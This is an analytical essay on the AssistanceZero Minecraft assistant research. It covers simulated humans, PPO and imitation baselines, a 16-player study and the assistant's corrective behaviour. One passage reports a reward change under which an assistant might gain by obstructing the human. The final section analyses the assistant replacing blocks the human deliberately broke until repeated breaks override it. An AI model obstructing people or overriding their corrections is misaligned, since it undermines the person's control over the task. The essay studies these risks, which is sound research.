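The evidence for the penalty is suggestive at best. Without it, the assistant's share drops by 7.1 points, and the margin of error on that difference is about 6.9 if the two results are independent. The 13 extra human actions are just inside their margin of error, and the completed percentage barely changes. The margins of error also seem to reflect only variation between test games. A second training run of the same version might give a different result, and Laidlaw and colleagues don't report one.

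The effect of the LSTM is much too large to be noise. Without it, the assistant contributes nothing, and the pair completes about as much of the house as a behaviour-cloned human does alone (70.8%). Laidlaw and colleagues expected memory to help in a POMDP, but a total loss is still surprising because the input already records who last changed each location. Removing the LSTM blocks also makes the network smaller, since they are two of the backbone's eight blocks, so the test can't separate the effect of memory from that of network size.

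### How far ahead the assistant looks

With a discount factor of 0.95, the next 60 steps account for 95% of the weight in the return. Sixty steps is 4% of a full episode, or about 48 seconds of play. Rewards more than 100 steps away together account for 0.6% of the weight.

The assistant therefore has almost no reason to accept a loss now for a gain later in the game. Giving up one correct block now is worthwhile only if it brings at least 13 extra correct blocks 50 steps later, or at least 169 if they come 100 steps later. An assistant might serve some people best by standing back for two minutes while they lay out the whole design, but this objective gives it little reward for doing so.

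A short horizon makes learning easier, though. The value head predicts the sum of future rewards, including the human's, and each reward adds noise. If every step's reward were independent and equally noisy, the variance of the sum would be about 10 times that of a single step with discounting, and up to 1,500 times without it. Early mistakes in building a house also rarely have lasting effects, since either player can remove a wrong block at any time, so short-sightedness probably does less harm here than in chess.

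The 64-step fragments set a similar limit on memory. Laidlaw and colleagues keep each fragment whole so that the LSTM can process its steps in order. If training stops at the edge of the fragment, as it usually does with this kind of network, the LSTM is directly trained to remember things for only about 50 seconds. It can carry information for longer in play, but it isn't specifically trained to.

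### Eighteen games with five people

The 18 games that Laidlaw and colleagues recorded used houses from the training set. In nine games, a person built alone, with instructions to work quickly and efficiently. In the other nine, an experienced Minecraft player helped without seeing the blueprint. The two could watch each other's actions but had no other way to communicate. Four of the five builders had played Minecraft before.

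They made three simulated humans from these recordings by behaviour cloning (BC), which is supervised learning of what a person did in each situation. BC-alone learned from the solo games, BC-with-assistant from the assisted games, and BC-combined from all 18. All three use the goal-informed version of the network described earlier, with the human's previous action as an added input.

Eighteen games is very little data for a network of this size, so training shuffles the block types to keep the models from memorizing them. For example, swapping oak and stone everywhere at once (in the world, the blueprint, the inventories and the recorded action) produces an equally valid example. The network then has to learn to place the blocks shown in the blueprint, instead of learning that people place oak. Training also uses dropout, which randomly switches off 70% of the network's internal signals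 so that it can't rely on any one of them.

Laidlaw and colleagues scored the predictions by cross entropy, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the action the person took. Lower scores are better. The code's instructions describe training without one of the five participants and then testing on that person, so the scores measure how well a model predicts someone it wasn't trained on. BC-combined scored 1.89 on solo games, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 15% for the correct action, assuming natural logarithms. The score rose to 2.41 without the shuffled block types, 2.56 without dropout, 2.40 without the previous action and 2.13 without the LSTM.

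The LSTM result conflicts slightly with the formal set-up, which assumes a human without memory. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that a model with memory can also represent a mixture of people, since early play may show whether the builder is skilled.

Two other simulated humans were trained on reward, without human data. One used PPO with a bonus for varied actions, which approximates Boltzmann rationality, a common assumption that people choose better actions more often but not always. The other used AlphaZero and could see the blueprint. The last three of the eight candidates are piKL models, each of which combines one of the BC models with search.

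| Simulated human | Cross entropy, person alone | Cross entropy, person with assistant | House built after 5 min (%) | After 10 min (%) | After 20 min (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96 | 99 | 100 |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| BC-alone | 2.11 | 2.15 | 13 | 30 | 58 |
| BC-with-assistant | 2.13 | 2.06 | 18 | 40 | 71 |
| BC-combined | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17 | 41 | 71 |
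| piKL-alone | 2.18 | 2.37 | 40 | 66 | 82 |
| piKL-with-assistant | 2.25 | 2.29 | 42 | 74 | 92 |
| piKL-combined | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44 | 75 | 91 |
| Real people | – | – | 42 | 80 | 95 |

The reward-trained models build more than twice as much as people do in the first five minutes, but they predict people's actions very poorly. The PPO model does worse than giving each of MBAG's 12,107 actions the same probability, which would score a cross-entropy of about 9.4. A house can be built in many orders that earn nearly the same reward. A model trained to maximize reward can settle on one order and give almost no probability to the others, including the one a person chooses.

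The BC models, by contrast, predict single actions well but build too slowly. After 20 minutes, BC-combined has finished only 71% of the house, compared with 95% for people. Laidlaw and colleagues suspect that errors compound. A small mistake puts the model in a situation the recordings don't cover, where it is more likely to make another, and over 1,500 steps it drifts far from anything a person did.

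### Adding search to imitation

The piKL models make up for this by planning. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method to make game-playing programs that were strong but still played like people. The method runs an ordinary tree search with the behaviour-cloned policy as the prior. The simulated human knows the blueprint, so this search can compute its rewards exactly.

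The constant $c_{\text{PUCT}}$ determines how far the search can move away from the imitated behaviour. A search tends to divide its simulations so that the PUCT scores of the actions stay about level. Write $\tau(a)$ for the BC model's probability of action $a$, $N$ for the number of simulations and $\pi(a)$ for the share that goes to $a$. Level scores then mean

$$Q(a) + \lambda\,\frac{\tau(a)}{\pi(a)} \approx \alpha, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi(a) \approx \frac{\lambda\,\tau(a)}{\alpha - Q(a)}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{c_{\text{PUCT}}}{\sqrt{N}},$$

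where $\alpha$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. This is also the policy that maximizes

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,\pi(a) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau \,\|\, \pi),$$

the expected value minus a penalty for departing from the BC model. Jacob and colleagues take the equivalence from earlier work by Grill and others. With a very large constant the search copies the BC model, and with a very small one it simply picks the best action.

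Suppose the BC model gives a 30% probability to placing a correct block and 70% to wandering off, and these actions have values of 1 and 0 after the rescaling used in AssistanceZero's search. With 100 simulations and the assistant's setting of $c_{\text{PUCT}} = 1$, the formula gives a 93% chance of placing the block. The simulated human needs a much larger constant to stay close to human behaviour. The table shows this calculation for the three constants Laidlaw and colleagues tried, next to their measurements for piKL-combined.

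| $c_{\text{PUCT}}$ | Chance of placing the block in the example | Cross entropy, alone | Cross entropy, with assistant | House after 5 min (%) | After 20 min (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 2.28 | 2.61 | 60 | 92 |
| 30 | 38% | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44 | 91 |
| 50 | 35% | 1.91 | 2.08 | 36 | 88 |

They chose 30, which comes closest to the speed of real people at five minutes (42%) without losing much accuracy. In the example, it raises the chance of a useful action only from 30% to 38%. A small increase like this at every step is apparently enough to keep the simulated human working toward the goal, since the share completed after 20 minutes rises from 71% to 91%.

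Laidlaw and colleagues changed the method to search without a value function, so it counts only the rewards it reaches in its simulations. Visit counts would give zero probability to any action the search never tries, and the cross entropy would be infinite if a real person took even one such action. They therefore replace the visit counts with the formula for $\pi(a)$ above, which gives every action some probability if the BC model does. The assistant's training partner also uses this version of the method.

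The search also assumes that the other player will do nothing. This avoids the need to predict the assistant, but it means the simulated human never plans to leave a wall for the assistant or to place a block as a hint. Any such habits must come from the BC part, which would have learned them from the nine assisted games. The assumption may also explain why adding search worsens prediction more in assisted games (from 1.99 to 2.20) than in solo games (from 1.89 to 1.98).

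In chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues found that search raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 53.2% to 54.3% for chess players rated around 1900, and from 57.8% to 58.5% for Go professionals. For chess players rated around 1100, the gain was only 0.2 percentage points. They suggest that stronger players plan more deeply, so a model that plans matches them better. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) reports a similar pattern among the top online chess players. Adding a chess engine's analysis to a model of human play cut the prediction error by about 22% for players rated above 3000, but by less than 1% for those rated between 2500 and 2800. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because most positions in the lower group had no engine analysis.

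Someone copying a house from a blueprint has little to calculate. It is hard to predict which wall they will work on next, and search can't help much with that. The case for using piKL in MBAG therefore depends on how fast it builds and on whether the assistants trained with it are better.

### Which partner trains the best assistant

Laidlaw and colleagues trained one assistant with each of the eight simulated humans, then tested every assistant with all eight for 100 games per pair. The assistants trained with the PPO and AlphaZero humans did worst, reducing the median number of human actions across the eight test partners from 241 without help to 227 and 212, respectively. The three assistants trained with piKL humans reduced it to between 176 and 182.

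Those medians may make piKL look better than it is, because three of the eight test partners are piKL models. Averaging the published results separately for the three BC partners and the three piKL partners gives a fairer comparison.

| Assistant's training partner | With BC humans: house completed (%) | With BC humans: human actions | With piKL humans: house completed (%) | With piKL humans: human actions |
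|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 67 | 189 | 88 | 244 |
| PPO | 67 | 187 | 90 | 228 |
| AlphaZero | 66 | 183 | 86 | 214 |
| BC-alone | 74 | 166 | 88 | 207 |
| BC-with-assistant | 74 | 161 | 87 | 194 |
| BC-combined | 76 | 162 | 90 | 205 |
| piKL-alone | 75 | 173 | 90 | 185 |
| piKL-with-assistant | 75 | 159 | 90 | 180 |
| piKL-combined | 76 | 162 | 90 | 182 |

The assistant trained with piKL-combined does as well with BC humans as the one trained with BC-combined, and clearly better with piKL humans (182 actions against 205), so its advantage comes from more than familiarity with its own partner. One possible reason is that a piKL human gets most of the house built, so the assistant practises on roofs and finishing work that a BC human often never reaches.

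The two reward-trained partners seem to have failed for different reasons. The PPO human took 389 actions alone and 401 with the assistant trained with it, so that assistant had not learned to help even its own partner, perhaps because a partner that builds nearly everything in five minutes leaves little to do. The assistant trained with the AlphaZero human did learn to help its partner, whose actions fell from 519 to 346. But it reduced BC-combined's actions only from 200 to 192, because it had learned to interpret a partner that doesn't behave like a person.

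Laidlaw and colleagues chose piKL-combined as the partner for their main assistant. It predicts real people better than the other two piKL models, at 1.98 against 2.18 and 2.25 on solo games, and it builds at close to human speed. The cross-play results alone were not enough to decide the choice, because piKL-with-assistant did slightly better on human actions, though with 100 games per pair the margin could be chance.

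All of these tests run one simulation against another, and every data-based candidate learned from the same five people. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), which studied the card game Hanabi, did more to account for differences between players. It drew the strength of the penalty $\lambda$ from a range to produce simulated players of varying skill, then trained a best response to them. MBAG's simulated human uses a single constant, so it can vary in skill only as far as the BC model has learned differences among its five builders. It also doesn't change as the assistant improves, whereas a person may start leaving certain jobs to an assistant that has proved good at them.

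## How much the assistant helps, in simulation and with people

When paired with a simulated human trained by behaviour cloning, AssistanceZero builds 27% of the average house and reduces the human's place and break actions by about a fifth. The best assistant that Laidlaw and colleagues trained with PPO, which learns without planning, builds 7%. Real players also needed fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone, but the evidence from people is much more limited than that from simulations.

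### Against PPO, with a behaviour-cloned human

To compare AssistanceZero with PPO, Laidlaw and colleagues trained every assistant with the same behaviour-cloned human model. They then ran 1,000 games per assistant with that model, on houses from the test set. Each PPO version in the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Assistant | House completed (%) | Human actions | Assistant's share of the goal (%) |
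|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 ± 1.0 | 200 ± 3 | – |
| PPO, with LSTM memory | 71.6 ± 1.0 | 203 ± 3 | 0.0 ± 0.8 |
| PPO, LSTM removed | 72.4 ± 0.9 | 200 ± 3 | 2.2 ± 0.7 |
| PPO, reward only for the assistant's own actions | 74.0 ± 0.9 | 200 ± 3 | 3.5 ± 0.7 |
| PPO, block-placing loss added | 74.1 ± 0.9 | 191 ± 3 | 7.2 ± 1.0 |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8 ± 0.9 | 158 ± 3 | 27.0 ± 1.5 |
| AssistanceZero, no search in play | 80.2 ± 0.9 | 158 ± 3 | 27.3 ± 1.3 |

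The human built 70.8% of the house when working alone and 52.8% with AssistanceZero (the total minus the assistant's share). So about 18 of the assistant's 27 percentage points replaced work the human would have done, and the other nine made the house more complete. With the assistant, the human took 21% fewer actions but built 25% less of the house, so it used slightly more actions for each part it built. Some of those extra actions may have gone into fixing the assistant's mistakes.

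### Why PPO learned to do so little

PPO does well in MBAG when it can see the blueprint. The simulated human trained with PPO, described in the previous section, finishes 96% of a house in five minutes, so the number of possible actions can't be the main obstacle. PPO struggles when the goal is hidden. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute this to the very noisy reward and to PPO having to learn, from that reward alone, both to predict the house and to act on its predictions.

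At the start of training, almost every block the assistant places is wrong. Suppose it places one of the nine solid block types, chosen at random, in an empty location where the house has a one-in-four chance of needing a block. The block is right about 3% of the time, so the expected reward is about −0.94. The assistant soon learns to stop placing and breaking blocks. It then rarely builds anything, so it rarely discovers when building earns reward.

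Even a good guess is hard to recognise from its rewards. If a certain kind of placement is right 60% of the time, its expected reward is +0.2, but each attempt earns +1 or −1, so it takes about 100 attempts before the average is two standard errors above zero. The shared reward adds more noise because it includes the human's actions. The behaviour-cloned human places or breaks a block about once every seven or eight steps. With a discount factor of 0.95, the human's future rewards add a variance of roughly 1.3 to the return, compared with 0.96 from the assistant's own block, which raises the number of attempts needed to more than 200. PPO subtracts a prediction of the return to reduce the noise, but this removes only the predictable part.

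AssistanceZero learns about the goal through a training loss that compares the goal head's predictions with the true block at all 1,100 locations after each step, even if the assistant did nothing. Once the goal head has learned that a block is 60% likely to be right, the search can directly compute the expected reward of +0.2 for placing it. The human's simulated actions still add noise to the returns in the search, but the assistant doesn't have to place hundreds of blocks to find out that placing them is a good idea.

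### Repairs to the reward

Laidlaw and colleagues tried to help PPO by rewarding the assistant only for its own place and break actions, which removes the noise from the human's rewards. They report that without this change, the assistant either moved around and did nothing useful or repeatedly placed and broke the same block.

A footnote warns that the change "could be dangerous", because the assistant may benefit from preventing the human from acting. Suppose the human is about to place an oak block in MBAG. Under the shared reward, the assistant gains almost nothing by placing it first, since the block earns the same point either way and arrives only a step or so sooner. It does better to work somewhere else. An assistant rewarded only for its own blocks gains a whole point by placing the block first, and might also gain by standing in the human's way. The results show no sign of obstruction,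 but the assistant builds only 7% of the house, so it has little opportunity to compete with the human.

The best PPO assistant isn't solving the assistance game, because Laidlaw and colleagues had to give up the shared reward to get any noticeable help out of PPO. The shared reward is meant to keep the assistant's interests in line with the human's.

The other useful fix was a block-placing loss. Whenever the assistant places a block where one is needed, this loss pushes its choice of block type towards the correct one, so it learns something even from placing the wrong type. The weight on this loss falls to zero over the first two million steps, after which PPO learns from reward alone.

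### Predicting the goal was not enough

If PPO fails because it has to learn to predict the goal from noisy rewards, training it to predict the goal directly should help. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this by giving PPO a goal-prediction head like AssistanceZero's and training it on the true houses. Their results for more than 20 versions of PPO allow seven comparisons between assistants that otherwise had the same design.

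| Memory | Reward | Block-placing loss | Assistant's share without goal prediction (%) | With goal prediction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Shared | No | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| LSTM | Shared | Yes | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| LSTM | Own actions | Yes | 0.0 | −1.1 |
| None | Shared | No | 2.2 | −1.0 |
| None | Shared | Yes | 0.3 | −3.0 |
| None | Own actions | No | 0.0 or 3.5 | 0.6 |
| None | Own actions | Yes | 7.2 | 2.8 |

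Goal prediction never raises the assistant's share by more than 0.6 points, and in four of the seven pairs it lowers the share by one to four points. The first row is probably the most informative, because that assistant has memory, a goal head and the shared reward, as AssistanceZero does, but builds only 0.1% of the house.

This suggests that PPO mainly struggles to turn a prediction into actions. Adding a goal head trains the shared part of the network to represent houses, but the policy head still has to learn by trial and error to use that knowledge, for example by placing oak when oak is likely. In AssistanceZero, the search uses the goal head's probabilities to work out which actions are best, and those actions become the policy head's training target.

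I would put more weight on this conclusion if the accuracy of PPO's goal head were known.

Laidlaw and colleagues don't report how well that head predicted houses. If it predicted them badly, prediction could still be the bottleneck. Training PPO on expected rewards computed from the goal head, instead of the actual +1s and −1s, would help settle the question, because PPO would then benefit from the predictions without any tree search.

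### Whether PPO had a fair chance

In the listed settings, PPO trains for 300 rounds, or about 4.9 million steps, while AssistanceZero trains for 500 rounds, or 8.2 million steps. The difference in computation is much larger because PPO needs one pass through the assistant's network per decision and AssistanceZero needs about 100. AssistanceZero therefore uses roughly 167 times as many passes to collect its experience. With equal computing time, PPO could have trained on far more steps.

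More steps probably wouldn't have closed the gap of 20 percentage points. PPO gets extra encouragement to act from the block-placing loss and a bonus for varied actions, both of which reach their final values after two million steps. The remaining 2.9 million steps were therefore a fair test of whether PPO could improve on reward alone, and the result was still 7%. But Laidlaw and colleagues don't publish learning curves, so readers can't tell whether the best version was still improving when training stopped.

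In other respects the comparison favours PPO. The 7.2% comes from the best of many versions, chosen by its results on the same kind of test that the table reports, and choosing a version this way tends to overstate its performance. The next best version in the full list of PPO experiments built only 2.8%.

The smaller PPO figures are uncertain. The version without an LSTM that earns reward only for its own actions builds 3.5 ± 0.7% of the house in the main comparison but 0.0 ± 0.0% in the full list, so the table above gives both values. If these are separate training runs of the same design, chance variation in training can shift the result by several points, and the stated margins don't include that variation. A shift of this size would hardly affect the comparison with AssistanceZero, but it could account for much of the ranking among the PPO versions.

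Planning with a goal head beats PPO only when the network also has an LSTM to retain information about what the human did. The best PPO assistant has no LSTM, but AssistanceZero makes no net progress on the building without one, as the previous section reported.

### Playing without search

AssistanceZero does about as well when it stops searching after training. The assistant then samples its actions directly from the policy head and builds 27.3% of the house, compared with 27.0% with search. Given the margins of error, the true difference could be about two percentage points in either direction. The human takes 158 actions in both cases.

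Laidlaw and colleagues tested AssistanceZero without search to rule out the possibility that it beats PPO because it uses more computation on each move. In this test, both assistants choose each action with a single pass through a network of similar size, and AssistanceZero's lead is as large as it is with search.

The search is useful in training because the policy head learns to choose actions by imitating it, as in AlphaZero. After 500 rounds, the policy head has apparently learned most of what a short search can find, and 20 more simulations rarely improve its choice.

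However, the test removes a search of only 20 simulations, and the earlier example of an unfinished wall showed that so few simulations can barely distinguish actions of nearly equal value. A search of several hundred might still improve the assistant's play. The partner was also the human model the assistant had trained with. With an unfamiliar partner, search could matter more, because the policy head would be less suited to that partner, or it could do harm, because the human-action head would predict the partner's actions badly.

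The result makes the assistant more practical to use, since a single pass per move needs much less hardware than a search running alongside Minecraft. It doesn't settle how large a search tree the training needs. Laidlaw and colleagues don't test a planner that looks only one step ahead, using the goal head's expected rewards and the value head. Such a planner might train the policy head nearly as well with much less computation.

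### Against assistants trained by imitation

Developers train most commercial AI assistants first to predict human-written text or code, then to imitate good responses. Laidlaw and colleagues built an MBAG version of each stage and compared the resulting assistants with AssistanceZero, this time with the piKL human as the partner.

The pretrained assistant works like GitHub Copilot, which suggests the next lines of a program. Laidlaw and colleagues had the behaviour-cloned human model build 10,000 houses from the training set, removed the blueprint from the recordings, and trained a network with memory to predict the builder's next action. When used as an assistant, the network takes the action it predicts a human builder would take next.

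It samples these actions at a temperature of 0.3, which means raising each probability to the power 1/0.3 and rescaling. This makes likely actions much more likely and is meant to keep the assistant from building when it is unsure, but it may also keep the assistant from building when it should. Suppose the network predicts a 30% chance that the builder will move forward and a 3.5% chance of each of 20 possible block placements. The placements total 70%, but after the adjustment the assistant moves forward more than 98% of the time.

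The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) assistant starts from the pretrained network and learns to imitate an expert, using the nine assisted games described in the previous section as data. Laidlaw and colleagues tested 540 combinations of settings with 100 games each, retested the best 20 with 1,000 games each, and kept the version that built the largest share of the house.

| Assistant | House completed (%) | Human actions | Assistant's share of the goal (%) |
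|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 ± 0.8 | 245 ± 4 | – |
| Pretrained | 89.8 ± 0.7 | 240 ± 4 | 2.3 ± 0.5 |
| SFT | 90.4 ± 0.7 | 241 ± 4 | 2.9 ± 0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6 ± 2.4 | 179 ± 11 | 26.0 ± 3.3 |

The two imitation assistants save the human four or five actions, which is within the margin of error. AssistanceZero saves 66, or 27%. The piKL human nearly finishes the house alone, so about 23 of the assistant's 26 points replace work the human would have done.

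AssistanceZero's margins are about three times as wide as the others, which is roughly what one would expect if it played 100 games instead of the 1,000 that the paper describes. Laidlaw and colleagues don't explain the difference. The saving of 66 actions is still far larger than the wider margin.

The SFT assistant's failure is limited evidence about imitation in general, because it learned from only nine games by one expert. The 540 combinations rule out a lack of tuning as the cause, but with hundreds of expert games it might do much better, since the expert it imitates is a good helper. AssistanceZero also depends on the 18 recorded games, because its simulated human learned from them, but it turns them into millions of steps of practice with a reward for every correct block. Expert games take a lot of work to collect, so getting more out of a few recordings is a real advantage if a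 simulator and a supply of known goals are available.

### The missing RLHF baseline

The paper doesn't compare AssistanceZero with an assistant trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that assistance games are meant to replace. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is only the first stage of the usual RLHF process and comes before any training on raters' preferences.

Laidlaw and colleagues give several reasons for stopping at SFT. RLHF normally treats the assistant as the only agent, but MBAG has a second player who acts at the same time. Raters of language models compare single responses to the same conversation, so in MBAG they would compare single actions after the same history. More than half of an assistant's actions are usually movements, and a rater would struggle to say whether moving left is more helpful than moving up. They also cite evidence from language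 models that SFT alone can perform nearly as well as full RLHF.

Single actions are hard to judge, but raters could compare a minute of play at a time, which would make the purpose of a movement much clearer. The comparison with language models is a weaker argument. SFT works well for them because the pretrained model is already very capable, whereas the SFT assistant in MBAG hardly helps at all, so further training on feedback could add much more.

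A summary for general readers on Laidlaw and colleagues' conference page says the comparison assistant was trained with "similar techniques to ChatGPT". The description is accurate for pretraining and SFT, but it could suggest that AssistanceZero has beaten RLHF. The experiments show that AssistanceZero beats a small imitation-trained assistant in a game where there was little data to imitate.

### Sixteen players

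The abstract of *Scalably Solving Assistance Games*, an earlier workshop paper (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2024), describes results only with simulated humans. The 2025 paper added the only published test of AssistanceZero with real players, a study of 16 people who each received a $20 gift card.

Each player got a different house from the test set and built it five times. The first was a solo practice round to get used to the controls and the house. The player then built it in four conditions: alone, with the SFT assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human assistant. Players could choose to see the whole blueprint, only the blocks they could place at that moment, or no blueprint. None of the assistants could see the blueprint, and according to the project website, the human expert hadn't seen the houses before. The players didn't know which assistant they had, or whether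 the three assistants were different.

After each round, the players rated the assistant's overall helpfulness from 1 to 5.

| Assistant | Average helpfulness (1–5), with 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| SFT | 1.7 ± 0.3 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 ± 0.4 |
| Expert human | 4.0 ± 0.5 |

The players also used significantly fewer place and break actions with AssistanceZero than alone (one-sided t-test, p < 0.05). They praised its ability to learn from corrections and said the SFT assistant was no help at all.

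Sixteen players are enough to show that AssistanceZero is more helpful than the SFT assistant, because the 1.4-point gap between their ratings is far larger than the margins of error. How close AssistanceZero comes to the expert is harder to judge. One of the paper's captions calls it "nearly as helpful" as the expert, while the text describes a "sizeable gap". The text seems more accurate, because 0.9 points is a considerable difference on a scale from 1 to 5, and AssistanceZero's rating of 3.1 is barely above the middle.

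### How much the players saved

Laidlaw and colleagues plot the reduction in actions but don't state its size or an exact p-value, and a statistically significant reduction can still be small. With 16 players, a one-sided test at the 0.05 level needs an average reduction of about 0.44 standard deviations. If the players' ratios of assisted to unassisted actions had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, an average reduction of 7% would be enough. A one-sided test is also easier to pass than the more common two-sided test, because it accepts results with a two-sided p-value of up to 0.10. The study therefore supports the claim that AssistanceZero reduces the number of actions people take, but it can't confirm that the reduction is close to the 27% found with the piKL human.

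Another problem is that players improve as they build the same house five times. The study therefore orders the conditions in a Latin square, so that each one comes first, second, third and fourth equally often. Practice then helps all four conditions about equally.

Practice can still distort individual results, even though the design balances the averages. Suppose practice alone cuts a player's actions by 5% per round. A player who builds alone in the first round and with a useless assistant in the fourth will appear to save 14%. If the order is reversed, the same assistant will appear to add 17%. These errors nearly cancel across all players, but they widen the spread, which makes a real saving harder to measure with only 16 players. The effect of practice on this measure is probably modest, though, because every house needs a minimum number of place and break actions, and a player with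 a blueprint can reduce the count only by making fewer mistakes.

That minimum is one advantage of counting actions instead of time. Another is that a player who stops to read the instructions or struggles with the controls takes longer but doesn't place more blocks. An action count also better reflects the assistant doing part of the work.

But the block count excludes walking, looking around and waiting for the assistant to finish, as well as the attention needed to check its work. A player could place a quarter fewer blocks and still take longer to finish the house. Completion times would also have tested AssistanceZero's actual objective, which rewards speed rather than fewer human actions. The summary for general readers says the assistant lets people build "with less effort", but a block count alone can't show that.

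Laidlaw and colleagues came closer to measuring effort in the survey, where they asked players whether they preferred building with the assistant to building alone. They plot the average answers to this and the other questions but discuss only the helpfulness ratings.

The expert's score of 4.0 comes from one person, an experienced Minecraft player from the same institution. Its confidence interval reflects disagreement among the 16 players and doesn't indicate how another expert would have done. The score shows that a human without the blueprint can be considerably more helpful than AssistanceZero, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how good human assistants generally are, let alone an upper limit on how good an assistant could be.

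### Replication

Laidlaw and colleagues' paper passed peer review for the International Conference on Machine Learning, but apparently no one has published an independent replication of the simulated results or the study with players.

The simulated results would be easier to check than the results with people, since the code and trained models are public. Repeating the training a few times with different random seeds would show how much AssistanceZero's 27% depends on chance, which no published figure shows. A new study with players would need more people, several experts and a record of how long each house took.

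The closest thing to outside use of AssistanceZero in Minecraft is BlockAssist, a demonstration by Gensyn, which builds a network for decentralized machine learning. Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist* describes an assistant that follows the AssistanceZero set-up and, after each episode, trains on a recording of the user's play. The announcement gives no measurements of how much the assistant helps, so BlockAssist can't count as a replication. Gensyn no longer maintains the project, according to its *BlockAssist (Paused)*.

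## Waiting, deferring and correcting mistakes

Laidlaw and colleagues describe three of the assistant's behaviours as emergent, meaning that they appeared in training although no part of the reward is specific to them. The assistant digs out a foundation after the human outlines it, finishes a roof the human began, and takes down a row of misplaced blocks after the human breaks one of them. In each case, a small action by the human changes the assistant's belief about many locations at once. This makes the assistant easy to correct while it is unsure, but doesn't guarantee that it will defer to the human once it is confident.

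### A foundation, a roof and a wall

Before the human marks out a foundation, the assistant doesn't know how big the house will be. Suppose it gives each of 20 ground blocks a 40% chance of needing to be removed. Breaking one has an expected reward of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the assistant leaves the ground alone. Once the outline encloses those blocks, the chance might rise to 95%. Breaking each block would then have an expected reward of 0.95 − 0.05 = +0.9, so the assistant can start digging even if it doesn't yet know what the floor will be made of.

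Laidlaw and colleagues call this behaviour "understanding pragmatic communication", which usually means interpreting a message by asking why the speaker chose it. But the outline may not be a message. The simulated human's search doesn't plan around the assistant, so it could have learned such signals only by imitating players in the assisted games. The assistant could also have learned just that people dig out what they have outlined, so ordinary inference would explain the clip equally well.

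The assistant needs to know more to build a roof, because it has to get both the shape and the material right. If the human's first few blocks raise the probability that the next block in the row is correct from 30% to 85%, the expected reward for placing it rises from −0.4 to +0.7. In the clip, the human then leaves to work on another part of the house, and the assistant continues building the roof.

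The human's absence also affects what the assistant can learn. Suppose the assistant is 70% sure that a block it has placed is right, and expects the human to break a wrong block with a 10% chance on each step. If the block is still there after ten steps, the probability that it is right rises to 87%. But an unbroken block is weaker evidence if the person has been facing away from it. The simulated human's network receives the whole grid at every step, while a player sees only what is on the screen, so the assistant may have learned to treat an unbroken block as stronger evidence than it is.

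In the clip of the too-tall wall, the assistant has to reconsider blocks it placed. If the goal head gives stone a probability of 0.9 at every location in the top row, breaking one of those blocks has an expected reward of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. If the probability of stone at the neighbouring locations falls to 0.3 after the human breaks one block, the expected reward for breaking a neighbour rises to 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so the assistant can gain by removing blocks the human never touched.

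Lowering the probability of stone from 0.9 to 0.3 takes strong evidence. The odds go from 9 to 1 down to 3 to 7, a factor of 21, so the human must be 21 times as likely to break the block if the row is wrong as if it is right. For example, the human might break a wrong block 21% of the time on a given step and a right one 1% of the time. If the human breaks a right block 5% of the time instead, one break lowers the probability only to 0.68, and the assistant should leave the neighbours in place. A second break lowers it to 0.34, and the assistant should start breaking them too. This fits the study, in which players praised the assistant for clearing several wrong blocks after they had broken one or two.

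The assistant can also generalize too far. A person who breaks one block may want a gap there, as in a battlement. Suppose the assistant assigns an 80% probability to a complete top row, 10% to a row with a gap at that location, and 10% to no row. The neighbours again have a 90% chance of being stone. With the more careful person's rates of 21% and 1%, the break changes the three probabilities to 16%, 42% and 42%. The neighbours still have a 58% chance of being stone, so breaking one has an expected reward of −0.16. The right response depends on how often houses have gaps in that position. Windows are common halfway up a wall, so the assistant should usually leave the neighbours alone there.

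### How often corrections work

The evidence for these behaviours is thin. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the three clips as examples, so they show that the behaviours occur but not how often. The players' comments come from real use and weren't selected in advance, but they are impressions from 16 people. The paper doesn't report how many corrections the players made, how many the assistant correctly extended to other blocks, or how many it extended to blocks that should have stayed.

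The project website also has full recordings of two participants, each building in all four conditions. A viewer could count the corrections in them, but two people are too few to give a reliable rate.

A controlled test would be fairly easy to run with the public code. An experimenter could start the game with a wall one row too tall, have the simulated human break one block in the extra row, and record whether the assistant removes the rest of that row. Repeating the test with a human who breaks a block to make a planned window would show how often the assistant removes too much. The assistant builds 27% of the house with the behaviour-cloned human, but that figure doesn't measure either behaviour because it combines successful corrections, failed ones and ordinary building.

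### Holding back, learning and yielding

"Deference" can mean doing nothing while unsure. AssistanceZero does this because placing a doubtful block has a negative expected reward, and because the human may soon show what they want by building. How well this works depends on how accurate the assistant's probabilities are. In the wall clip, the assistant presumably built the extra row because it was wrongly confident that the row belonged there.

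The word can also mean treating a correction as evidence. The goal head can learn to do this because it learns from the true blueprint in games where the simulated human breaks wrong blocks. It can learn that a broken block was probably a mistake and that its neighbours may be mistakes too.

In a stronger sense, deferring means yielding to the human even when the assistant is confident that the human is wrong. The method doesn't require this. After the human breaks a stone block and leaves air, the assistant gains by putting the stone back whenever it still assigns stone a probability above one half. The table shows how many times a person would have to break the same block before the assistant stopped replacing it, at the two slip rates from the wall example.

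| Assistant's initial confidence in the block | Breaks needed if the human slips 1% of the time | Breaks needed if the human slips 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 2 |
| 99% | 2 | 4 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 5 |
| 99.99% | 4 | 7 |

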